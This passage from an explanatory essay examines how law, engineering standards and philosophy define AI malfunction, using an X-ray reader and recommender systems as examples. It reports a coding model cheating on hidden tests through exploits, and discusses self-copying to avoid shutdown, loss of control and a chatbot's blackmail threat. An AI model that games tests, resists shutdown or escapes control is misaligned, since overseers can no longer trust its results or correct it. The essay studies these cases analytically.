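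The refusal is acceptable because the user was not entitled to help with reading the neighbour's email. A company that publishes its limits offers help within those limits. OpenAI's chain of command, for example, puts OpenAI's rules above users' instructions. The user is disappointed but has not lost anything the company offered. If the user gets the help with a clever prompt, the model has malfunctioned by the developer's standard, assuming the developer intended it to resist such prompts.

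A limit affects what users are entitled to only if they had a reasonable way of knowing about it, as with the driver and the leaded fuel. Developers therefore cannot excuse every refusal by forbidding things in the small print. Suppose a company advertises a medical assistant that answers questions about any licensed drug, but secretly instructs it to refuse questions about a competitor's drugs. When the assistant refuses, it does what the company intended, but the user is still entitled to an answer because the company promised one.

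Models can also refuse by mistake. A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a running program. If the model refuses because it associates "kill" with violence, it fails both the programmer and the model's developer, who never meant to forbid the question.

| What the model does | By the developer's intentions | By what this user is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a request that the published rules forbid | Works | Works |
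| Complies with such a request | Malfunctions | No failure |
| Refuses because of a secret rule that contradicts the advertising | Works | Malfunctions |
| Refuses a harmless request by mistake | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |

The entry for compliance with a forbidden request shows a gap in the user's standard. The person who receives the instructions has no complaint, but the neighbour does, and the neighbour may never have used the model. One could widen the standard to cover what the public may expect of a product, such as that it will not help strangers read their email. But then many of the people whose expectations set the standard would not be users.

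## How law and engineering standards define malfunction

Because a product can harm people who never bought it, governments and standards bodies have written their own definitions of malfunction rather than leaving the standard solely to makers and buyers. They use these definitions to decide which faults a manufacturer must report, who pays for an injury and what engineers must fix.

### Specifications and labels

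Companies that make medical devices for the US market must report certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a malfunction as the "failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim on the label, and the intended performance depends on the use for which the company labels or markets the device.

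The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), part of the online edition of the same code, defines intended use by the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. Regulators don't have to find out what the developer privately had in mind, because advertisements, statements and the design of the device can all be evidence of this intent. A company therefore can't advertise a general detector and later say that it intended a narrower one. Knowing that doctors have found a new use for a device doesn't by itself mean that the company intends that use. But if a distributor sells the device for a new purpose, it must label the device for that purpose, and the intended use can change as a result, much as the drinks machine's function changed in Panama.

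Whether the X-ray reader malfunctions therefore depends on its label, as it did on the developer's intention. If the label specifies 90% accuracy at any hospital, the reader malfunctions at the new one. If the label lists only A and B, the new hospital has used the reader outside its label. One could argue that the reader still fails to "perform as intended" at A and B, since the labelled use is detection, but a regulator who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

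If a malfunction hasn't caused death or serious injury, the manufacturer has to report it only if a recurrence, in that device or a similar one, would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm. The reader raises false alarms at the new hospital. The same weights would classify every patient as healthy at a hospital whose scans carried B's mark, and so miss every case of the disease. That failure is much more likely to meet the reporting condition.

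The regulation also lists "improper or inadequate design" separately from malfunction among the ways a device can contribute to an injury. This is poor evidence that a design fault is not a malfunction, because items on the list overlap. The list also includes "failure", and the FDA's rules on monitoring devices after sale, also in the eCFR, define device failure in nearly the same terms as malfunction.

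### Faults that no single report reveals

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how this reporting system handles devices that use machine learning. They matched 823 such devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Of these reports, 857 (91%) recorded a malfunction, 84 an injury and 2 a death. Among reports about other medical devices, 77% recorded a malfunction.

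Two products, a machine for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. The database does not record how often people use each device, and the makers of these two may report more diligently, so their high counts don't show that they are the worst products.

The categories were also unreliable. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. One injury report concerned a false negative from a heart analysis, which the manufacturer later traced to a human analyst. Both death reports either included a statement that the death was unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved.

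Babic and colleagues are more concerned about problems that never reach the database. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still have been right, since one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong with it, although no single case could show this. A single case couldn't reveal that a device makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than with another, either. Doctors may also ignore a device they find useless without reporting it.

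The new hospital would have this trouble with the X-ray reader, because each false alarm looks like the one wrong answer in ten that the developer had admitted. The hospital would have to count the errors to notice a problem. If a reader is right nine times in ten and its errors are independent, it will get five or fewer right in only about one in 600 sets of ten. So a hospital that found only five right answers among its first ten confirmed diagnoses would have good reason to stop using the reader. The national database would be less help, because none of the 943 reports included the event's location.

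Babic and colleagues say that such problems do not fit the FDA's usual idea of a malfunction. This is due more to the way people file reports than to the wording of the definition. A device that gives everyone an 80% chance of disease meets the definition because it fails to perform as intended, but people report events one patient at a time, based on whether each could lead to death or serious injury. The remedy Babic and colleagues suggest would address this by having manufacturers report every three months on significant changes in a device's training data or conditions of use, and on checks of whether it treats similar patients alike.

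Recalls also suggest that the reports miss many problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in the FDA's database and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched.

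The most common type of problem reported for the recalled devices concerned how people used them (12 devices), followed closely by problems with the software (11) and the output (10). Ren and colleagues conclude that deviations in use most often triggered recalls. Their data can't quite show this, because the researchers recorded whether anyone had reported such a problem with a device, not why the device was recalled. If they are right, a recall may sometimes be the proper response to a device that meets all its specifications but people keep using wrongly.

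### Vehicles that work as built

Car makers use one standard for systems that fail to meet their specifications and another for systems that meet them but are still dangerous. The first is *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and usually called ISO 26262. It covers hazards caused by the "malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's electronics. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on automated driving, describes this as a deviation from specified behaviour.

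These deviations include random hardware failures, such as a chip that stops working, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or production. If the specification requires multiplication and a programmer types x+y, the result is a systematic failure. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 would therefore say that the program malfunctions, although according to Floridi and colleagues it only has a design error.

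A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it departs from the specification. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards from systems that are free of the faults covered by ISO 26262. Its examples include a system that can't perceive its surroundings correctly, one that handles variations in sensor input badly, and one that makes decisions people don't expect. It states that these causes are relevant to systems that use machine learning.

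The standard calls the underlying problem a functional insufficiency. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that this means either an insufficient specification or insufficient performance by the system. An insufficiency may do no harm until the car encounters a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition.

Suppose a car's camera network fails to recognise a person who is pushing a bicycle across the road. The explanation determines which standard applies:

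| Why the network missed the person | Classification | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory chip failed and corrupted a weight | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| A programmer's mistake turned every image upside down before the network received it | Systematic failure | ISO 26262 |
| The network ran exactly as trained, but could not pick out the person against a low sun | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
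| Nobody had specified that the car must stop for people pushing bicycles | Insufficient specification | ISO 21448 |

Misclassification by a trained network normally falls under ISO 21448. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) uses an object detector's wrong classifications as its example of what the standard covers. If hospitals used the same scheme, the X-ray reader would have a functional insufficiency, and a scan from the new hospital with A's mark on it would be the triggering condition.

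However, the boundary depends on how engineers write the specification. If they require the network to find 99.9% of pedestrians in daylight and it finds 95%, it has deviated from specified behaviour. If they specify only the architecture and the training data, the same network still meets its specification. *STEAM & MoSAFE* notes that both standards deal with insufficiencies in components, but that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those in AI components well enough.

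ISO 21448 also directs engineers to look for dangers that the specification leaves out. It sorts situations into four groups by whether they are safe and whether they are known. The worst group contains unsafe situations that nobody has yet identified. For the X-ray developer, a hospital with A's mark and a different disease rate was in that group until the new hospital started using the reader. A deliberate search for unfamiliar conditions might have found the problem, though a check against the specification would not have.

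### What the standard for AI in vehicles adds

In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the existing division, adapting ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction and extending ISO 21448 for those that are insufficient. Its additions include a model of what causes errors in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on managing data and on monitoring a system after release.

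ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a system that adjusts an engine and doesn't need to perceive the road. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes another such system, which estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. This system has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar, so the study applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 but not ISO 21448.

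ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 covers "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, and it counts the trained model as one. An engineer can therefore record that a model's outputs are not good enough without finding a broken part or a programming mistake.

But someone still has to define "good enough." *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already derived acceptable error rates for the AI component from the level of risk that is acceptable for the whole vehicle. According to the paper, no such derivation is available for cars that drive themselves under some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Without one, engineers can't say how many errors would make a network insufficient.

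### The safety people are entitled to expect

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) also relies on what companies tell the public. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers of high-risk systems also have to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee. Even if its instructions mentioned only hospitals A and B, the X-ray developer would have to consider the chance that other hospitals would buy the reader.

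The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to harms including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not define malfunctioning, but it has less need to because the definition also covers incidents. If a system for sorting job applications illegally rejects older people, this can still be a serious incident even if the system did exactly what its training rewarded.

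Compensation falls under a separate law, Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products, which treats software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to the Directive's preamble, the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer expects. If the same reader harmed two patients, the same standard would therefore apply to both, even if their hospitals had read different brochures. Courts do, however, consider how the manufacturer presented the product.

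Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later. This differs from Floridi and colleagues' avoidability test, under which a new and better model can turn an old one's side effects into a misfunction.

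Under the Directive, showing a malfunction is one way to prove a defect. If an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary circumstances caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in someone's hand, the court must presume that the product was defective. This presumption would seldom help a patient whom the X-ray reader had wrongly labelled healthy, because an incorrect "healthy" result looks the same as a correct one. The patient might instead rely on a rule for technically complex cases, under which the court must presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that one is likely.

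These rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the rules into national law by that date. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. People will bring claims under national law, but the Directive leaves member states little room to change the test for a defect.

### Loss of control as a malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses "malfunction" more broadly than any of these laws and standards, to cover both unreliability and loss of control. It therefore puts an invented date of birth in the same general category as an AI system that escapes human control, though the second could be far more serious.

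The grouping makes sense if intentions set the standard, as the report's glossary implies. Neither the developer nor the user wanted the invented date or the escape. In malicious use, by contrast, the user gets the harmful result they wanted. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, can arise even if every system works as intended.

If training history set the standard, the grouping would be harder to defend. A system that resisted control because training had rewarded resistance would be working as selected. The report would need to put it in a different category from a system that resisted control because of a corrupted weight, even if both were equally dangerous.

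Defining malfunction by intentions also leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a user instructs a model to copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down, and the model succeeds. It has done what the user intended but not what the developer intended, so the case could count as malicious use, malfunction, or both. If a developer built a system to be uncontrollable, people could lose control of it without any malfunction.

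### What a legal definition can settle

Definitions of malfunction can differ because they serve different purposes. In 1893 the US Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables for import duties because people ate them with dinner and not as dessert, while botanists classed them as fruit, and both were right for their purposes. Similarly, a network that misclassifies what it sees may be malfunctioning under the FDA's rule but merely insufficient under ISO's. The FDA wants to hear about dangerous devices whatever the cause, while a car maker needs to know whether to replace a chip or collect more pictures of people against a low sun.

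None of these definitions judges malfunction by training history. This is only weak evidence against the etiological view, because lawmakers have a reason to avoid that standard even if it is the right account of function. If a product counted as working properly whenever it did what training had rewarded, a company could escape its duties by choosing a bad objective.

The laws don't give much support to the developer's private intentions either. US device law and the AI Act both rely on labels, advertisements and other public evidence of intentions, so their standard is close to what buyers are entitled to expect. A philosopher who thinks that functions depend on the designer's actual intentions can reply that courts use public evidence because they can't read minds. But that doesn't explain why a company should be bound by an advertisement that its engineers never meant to satisfy. The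 better explanation is that the law protects people who relied on the advertisement, whatever the device's function really was.

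## What to say when the standards conflict

A court can decide who pays when an AI system reads X-rays badly without settling what the system is for. But to say how the system ought to work, we have to settle its purpose, which requires a way to choose between conflicting standards. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) makes the fullest attempt to rank these standards, as its account of trustworthiness depends on what counts as a malfunction.

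### Design functions and etiological functions

Many philosophers hold that being trustworthy takes goodwill or good character, which machines may well lack. Simion and Kelp instead define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. Its design function is whatever its designer intended it to do, so even a failed invention has one. Its etiological function comes from how earlier things of its type benefited people. Knives, for example, are for cutting because earlier knives benefited people by cutting.

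When these functions conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological norms override the design norms. Their main reason is that the most important thing for something with a function is to fulfill it reliably, and working as the designer intended doesn't guarantee this. They add that designers who discover a more reliable way for a product to do its job usually build it into later versions.

Their test case is a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest, most common tumours. In a worse version, the design includes a line that makes the system crash whenever it encounters one. Both versions do exactly what their designs require. But cancer-diagnosis systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so both versions malfunction by the etiological standard, which takes precedence here.

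The verdict is right, but it supports the override rule less than it seems to. Simion and Kelp define design functions by the designer's intentions, yet they judge this system by its design plan. If the designer wanted the system to catch every tumour but drew up a bad plan, the system already fails by the designer's intentions, so there is nothing to override.

The override rule makes a difference only if the designer wanted the system to miss simple tumours. Suppose the doctors at a hospital never miss those, so a developer builds them a system that looks only for rare ones. The rule implies that the system malfunctions when it misses a simple tumour if its type is "cancer-diagnosis system", but not if its type is "rare-tumour detector". "Rare-tumour detector" seems the fairer description if the developer explained the plan to the doctors, and "cancer-diagnosis system" if the developer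 didn't. So we can't use the rule to settle this case until we know what the developer told the doctors.

### Which history counts

The etiological function in this account depends on what earlier products of the type did for people (product history), not on which behaviours training kept in one network (training history). Simion and Kelp don't discuss training history, but it is easy to substitute it for product history, and doing so reverses the override rule's verdict.

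The best example of this is a reward-seeking model, which tries to score well with whatever is grading it, whether or not it does the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports evidence of this in models from several developers. In one case, when METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

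Suppose a developer wants a model to write working code and rewards it for passing tests, and the model learns to pass them by cheating. Later, a corrupted weight causes one copy to stop cheating, and its scores drop.

| History used | Etiological function | The cheating model | The honest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product history | Writing code that works, because people kept using earlier models that did | Malfunctions | Works |
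| Training history | Scoring well on the tests | Works | Malfunctions |

An etiological function based on product history agrees with the developer's intention, so the rule overrides that intention only when the function is based on training history. The override assumes that training rewarded the cheating, which will not always be true. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking* also cites a finding by Anthropic that steering a model away from its internal representation of a grader lowered its reward during training, which suggests the representation had been helping the model earn reward.

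Simion and Kelp's argument supports only the version with product history. On their account, an etiological function must benefit people, and nobody benefits from a high score for a program that doesn't work. But product history can also favor cheating. If companies choose coding models by published test scores, the models that cheat best on those tests may sell best until the buyers notice.

### Whether functions create obligations

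In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, one of four replies to Simion and Kelp published in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, Choi doubts that having a function creates any obligation. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles for her whole life. Her maker intended her to navigate, and she has survived partly because of this skill, but she has no obligation to do it. Choi thinks the AI in a satellite navigation device is in much the same position.

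He considers and rejects several defences of the obligation. The device might have a positive attitude towards navigating well, but that would only make navigating rational for it. It might have a duty to preserve itself, like the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, and navigating well might be how it survives. But that leaves unexplained why it should preserve itself. If the answer is that it should benefit people because its makers programmed it to, the defence depends on the claim that design functions create obligations, which is the point in dispute.

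Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that a function requires a thing to fulfil it only when the thing is functioning normally in normal conditions. A navigation device that nobody installs is not in normal conditions, and one in a car that nobody drives is not functioning, so neither violates this requirement.

This answers an objection about idle devices, but Choi's navigator isn't idle. She could be sitting in a car, in good health and in normal traffic, and still be free to give up navigating. So his objection still applies to obligations, but it does little to undermine the idea of malfunction, which requires only a standard that a thing can fall short of. If the navigator lost her sense of direction, the bioengineer's work would have failed by the bioengineer's standard, but she would have done nothing wrong.

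The reply still helps in judging malfunctions because it refers to "normal conditions". If product history sets the standard, normal conditions for an X-ray reader are roughly those of the ordinary hospitals where such readers have helped people, including the hospitals' various marks and disease rates. The new hospital is one of these, so the reader that follows hospital A's mark malfunctions there. If training history sets the standard, normal conditions are those of the training scans, and the new hospital is a mismatch. The choice of history therefore also determines which failures a developer can blame on the surroundings.

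### A recommender that keeps people watching

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises a problem about harmful functions. YouTube's recommender system chooses videos to keep people watching, which earns advertising revenue. Researchers have linked this to its tendency to recommend conspiracy theories. If keeping people watching is its function and it does this reliably, Simion and Kelp's account implies that it is as trustworthy as a system can be, a conclusion Carter considers plainly wrong.

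Simion and Kelp could avoid the result by counting only representational functions, which involve getting something right about the world, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. But then AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system whose function is to write useful code, not to represent anything, would fail to qualify as trustworthy, just like the YouTube recommender, although it has done nothing comparable to what the recommender did.

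Kelp and Simion accept that all functions count. They say the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories or doing what is morally right, because it has no such functions. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who can be relied on to kill when the boss orders it. The harm is a reason for people to use the recommender with caution, modify it or abandon it, but these moral norms apply to the people rather than to the recommender.

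This account works better for malfunction than for trustworthiness. Someone who asks whether a recommender is trustworthy probably wants to know more than whether it holds people's attention. But a landmine that explodes under a child may be working perfectly, and saying so doesn't excuse whoever laid it.

However, the exchange leaves out misfunction, in which a thing performs its function but has an avoidable harmful side effect. Suppose the recommender keeps people watching for 60 minutes a day, and a comparable one could keep them watching for 59 without the conspiracy theories. The recommender then misfunctions because the harm is avoidable, even if its only function is to keep people watching. If the alternative kept them watching for only 20 minutes, it would be much less useful to YouTube, and the harm would be more like a petrol car's exhaust.

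Carter also moves between the two histories. He says that accurate predictions explain why people continue to use cancer-diagnosis systems, which is product history. But when he denies that ChatGPT has a representational function, his reason is that OpenAI optimised it for conversational fluency, which is training history. Many people use ChatGPT to find things out, and its answers are presumably part of the reason it is still in use. By product history, then, it may well have the function of giving correct answers, and a fluent but false answer would be a failure.

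### Norms from a social practice

In another reply, the philosopher Rune Nyrup also objects to the verdict on recommenders and proposes a different source of norms. As Kelp and Simion summarise his proposal, an AI system plays a human-like role in social practices, so its obligations come from the norms that should govern those practices. These are roughly the norms that would best allow each practice to achieve its social function.

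The proposal works well for the X-ray reader. Diagnosis is a practice with norms about evidence, and a radiologist who ignored the lungs and relied on the letter in the corner would violate them, no matter how often the guesses were right. The reader is therefore defective by the same norms at hospitals A and B as well as at the new one. This judgment doesn't depend on what its developer intended or what its training rewarded.

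Kelp and Simion argue that appealing to social practices doesn't help with YouTube's recommender. If the social function of the practice is to recommend watchable content, the recommender may serve it perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Nyrup grants that practices can have unjust ends, and suggests defining a practice as something that benefits everyone or lets people hold one another accountable. By that definition, what happens on YouTube may not be a practice, in which case the recommender would have no norms to break. Kelp and Simion also don't want to say that moral norms bind whatever takes part in a practice, because machines have replaced people in factories and it would be odd to conclude that those machines have moral duties.

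They are right about the duties, but a practice also has standards of good work. A weld has to hold whether a person or a robot makes it, so a robot whose welds crack is malfunctioning by the standard for welders. Nyrup's norms can supply such standards without being moral norms for machines. The norms are less suitable when people disagree about what the norms of a practice should be. A network that violates a norm nobody has yet adopted may be a bad product, but calling the violation a malfunction would be a misleading way to argue for the norm.

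### Naming the standard each time

Perhaps the standards don't need to be ranked. One could always say which standard a system fails to meet, replacing "the reader malfunctions" with "the reader malfunctions by its developer's intentions". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly holds that asking whether a system is aligned makes sense only once we know for whom, to what degree and by what standard.

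Judging a system against each standard separately is more useful to an engineer than giving a single verdict, because the combination of standards the system passes and fails often shows where the problem is.

| Case | Fails by | Passes by | What to repair | Who answers for it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader that follows the hospital's mark | Developer's intentions | Training history | The training data, and then the weights by retraining | The developer |
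| Detector built for academic writing but sold for all writing | What buyers are entitled to expect | Developer's intentions | The detector or the advertisement | The seller |
| Model that refuses to help someone read a neighbour's email | What the user wants | Developer's intentions, and what the user is entitled to expect | Nothing | Nobody, since nothing went wrong |

The danger is that a company will choose its standard after seeing the result. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a related argument that the target must be fixed before anyone judges a system misaligned. If any harmful outcome counts as proof of misalignment, the term can be used to explain every failure, and nobody can test the explanation. Harm is an unreliable test because a sound system can cause it by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. In the same way, a developer who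 names the standard before release can't later claim that its scan reader was meant to sort hospital scans.

An engineer may also want to know which part of a network has failed, and standards for whole systems don't directly identify it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) derives a component's function from the system's. It gives a system a "deployment function" of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is then whatever it does that contributes to this, even if nobody knows about it. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function, since the Romans wanted concrete that would last in the sea.

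This fills a gap in the intention-based account, which couldn't give functions to parts that nobody designed. If a unit in a good X-ray reader helps to detect disease by responding to shadows, it has that function, and it malfunctions if it stops. But it has the function only because it contributes, so a unit that has never contributed can't be failing at anything. In the reader that follows the mark, the unit that responds to the mark doesn't help with diagnosis, but it isn't broken. For a librarian who uses the same network to sort scans by hospital, that unit has a function and performs it well. So a part's function, like the whole network's, depends on whose purpose we judge it by.

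Relative verdicts are incomplete. A patient whose diagnosis was missed wants to know whether the reader was defective, and a list of the standards it met and failed is a poor answer. In practice someone has to pick the standard that suits the purpose, as the FDA and ISO do.

### Dropping the word

Another option is to stop saying that trained models malfunction. Engineers would speak of design faults and misalignment instead, and keep "malfunction" for things like failed chips.

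People already use "malfunction" in incompatible ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) counts misalignment as one kind of malfunction and calls the rest, such as failures of reliability, "pure malfunction". *The Shadow Self* (2026) treats misuse, malfunction and misalignment as three separate kinds of loss of control. The difference can change the meaning of a safety claim. The *Playbook* holds that people are unlikely to lose control of an AI system unless it malfunctions. A reader who treats malfunction and misalignment as separate would take this to mean that people are unlikely to lose control of a misaligned model that works properly, which is almost the opposite of what the *Playbook* means.

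Calling the problem a "design fault" helps an engineer fix the X-ray reader and the flattering GPT-4o. The fault in each came from training, so the remedy is to change the training, and comparing copies or replacing servers would waste time. The term also draws attention to the developer, who chose the data and the rewards.

The proposal is bad advice for faults in a single copy, such as the ones that put Thai characters into Claude's English answers, because changing the training would not fix them. Engineers need a word for a copy that does worse than other copies of the same model, and "malfunction" is the ordinary one. So the proposal is reasonable for models but not for running copies. It also can't release anyone from a legal duty. A medical device manufacturer that calls every problem with its device a design fault still has to report any problem that the FDA would count as a malfunction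 and that would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again.

"Misaligned" is not much clearer than "malfunction," the word it would replace. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common sense in which an AI system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. In that sense, a network that misreads a murky scan and one that schemes against its developer are both misaligned, though an engineer would treat them very differently. Replacing "malfunction" only moves the confusion to another word unless people also agree on whose intentions count.

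### Systems with goals of their own

"Malfunction" may also be the wrong word if a system has goals. A guard who takes a bribe to let a thief in has acted wrongly and disobeyed his employer, but he hasn't malfunctioned. Some AI systems might be more like the guard than like a broken lock.

The comparison requires a way to tell which systems have goals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the point that a system can have a function without having goals, as a heart does. He argues that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned. In supervised learning, a network receives an input, produces an output and is then given the correct answer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its answer to one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next, so it could not learn to give an answer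 for its effect on what followed.

In reinforcement learning, what a system does affects what it meets next, and it gets a reward instead of the correct answer. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward each move will lead to in the long run. After each move it corrects the estimate using this error:

error = reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next move) − (estimated value of the move just made)

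γ makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and each correction removes half the error. In one game, a player can either pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door. Opening the door earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10 points.

1. The first time through, opening the door has an error of 0, so its estimate stays at 0. Opening the chest has an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 5.
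2. The second time, opening the door has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25.

The estimate for the coin can never go above 1, so the system now prefers the door because of what is behind the door. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. On his view, a system is an agent if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that accounts for how its outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. He holds that all and only agents have goals in this sense.

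The X-ray reader learned from labelled scans, so it is not an agent and can't disobey anyone. The CoinRun system is an agent, but its goal is harder to identify. If an agent's goal comes from the feedback it was trained to increase, this one's goal is presumably to get the reward for the coin, and it fails by its own standard when it runs past the coin. If the goal is whatever best explains the agent's path, then its goal is to go right, and it succeeds. A system's own goals are therefore no easier to determine than its functions.

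Butlin also considers a network that learns, by supervised learning, to copy an agent's every move. He denies that the copy is an agent, although it behaves exactly like one, because its learning took no account of consequences. This distinction matches a difference in repair, since an engineer would change the agent by changing its rewards or environment, but would change the copy by correcting the examples it learned from.

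In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, but noted that developers sometimes trained them further by reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this further training as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These models write out many steps before answering, each step becomes part of the input for the next, and training can reward the final result. They probably meet Butlin's conditions for agency, at least on tasks like those rewarded in training.

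Threatening or defiant words are poor evidence of agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a chatbot that told a user, "I can blackmail you". A model can write that sentence because it is a likely continuation of the conversation, without wanting anything. The coding model that cheats is a better candidate for disobedience, especially if its instructions forbid it to look for the hidden tests and it mentions the ban in its written reasoning before looking for them anyway.

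Ordinary disobedience doesn't seem to require a general ability to recognise a boundary and stop. A dog that knows "stay" and runs off has disobeyed, whatever it understands about norms in general. Some people still deny that a system like the coding model can disobey. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that penalties in training correct only the violations that developers have already seen, and don't give a system that general ability. If that is right, the coding model has a tendency that the ban failed to remove, but it didn't defy the ban.

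Blame is a separate question. According to *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), people generally agree that AI systems are not moral agents and can't be held morally accountable. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* gives a reason that applies even to very capable agents. Suppose an agent's reward function, fixed in advance, ranks cheese above grapes. The agent may choose grapes by mistake or out of ignorance, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently. Nor can it learn to prefer them, because the reward function sets the goal of its learning. Adding a higher-order reward function for choosing among lower ones doesn't solve the problem, since that function would also be fixed in advance. Sripada concludes that an agent whose designer gave it a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does.

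The argument may prove too much. Sripada accepts that if humans are also reinforcement learners, which he calls an open question, they are not truly responsible either. But developers can choose a machine's reward function, and nobody chose theirs in the same way. Even on a view that grants machines more agency, blaming the coding model would help only if it changed what the model did next.

Calling the model disobedient helps an engineer because it suggests investigating what goal the model was pursuing and whether it behaves differently when it believes nobody is grading it. But the model may also be malfunctioning. If the developer intended it to follow instructions, it fails to do what it is for when it disobeys them, just as a guide dog does when it ignores commands.

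It also leaves the responsibility with people. Fei Song's symposium paper, *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), places trust in a whole network, in which the technology has to be reliable and the people trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat people unjustly even when every part of it is reliable or well-meaning. The same objection applies to responsibility. The team that chose the rewards, the company that let the model reach the hidden tests and the customer who asked only for a high score may each have acted reasonably, but someone still has to be given the job of checking whether the code works.
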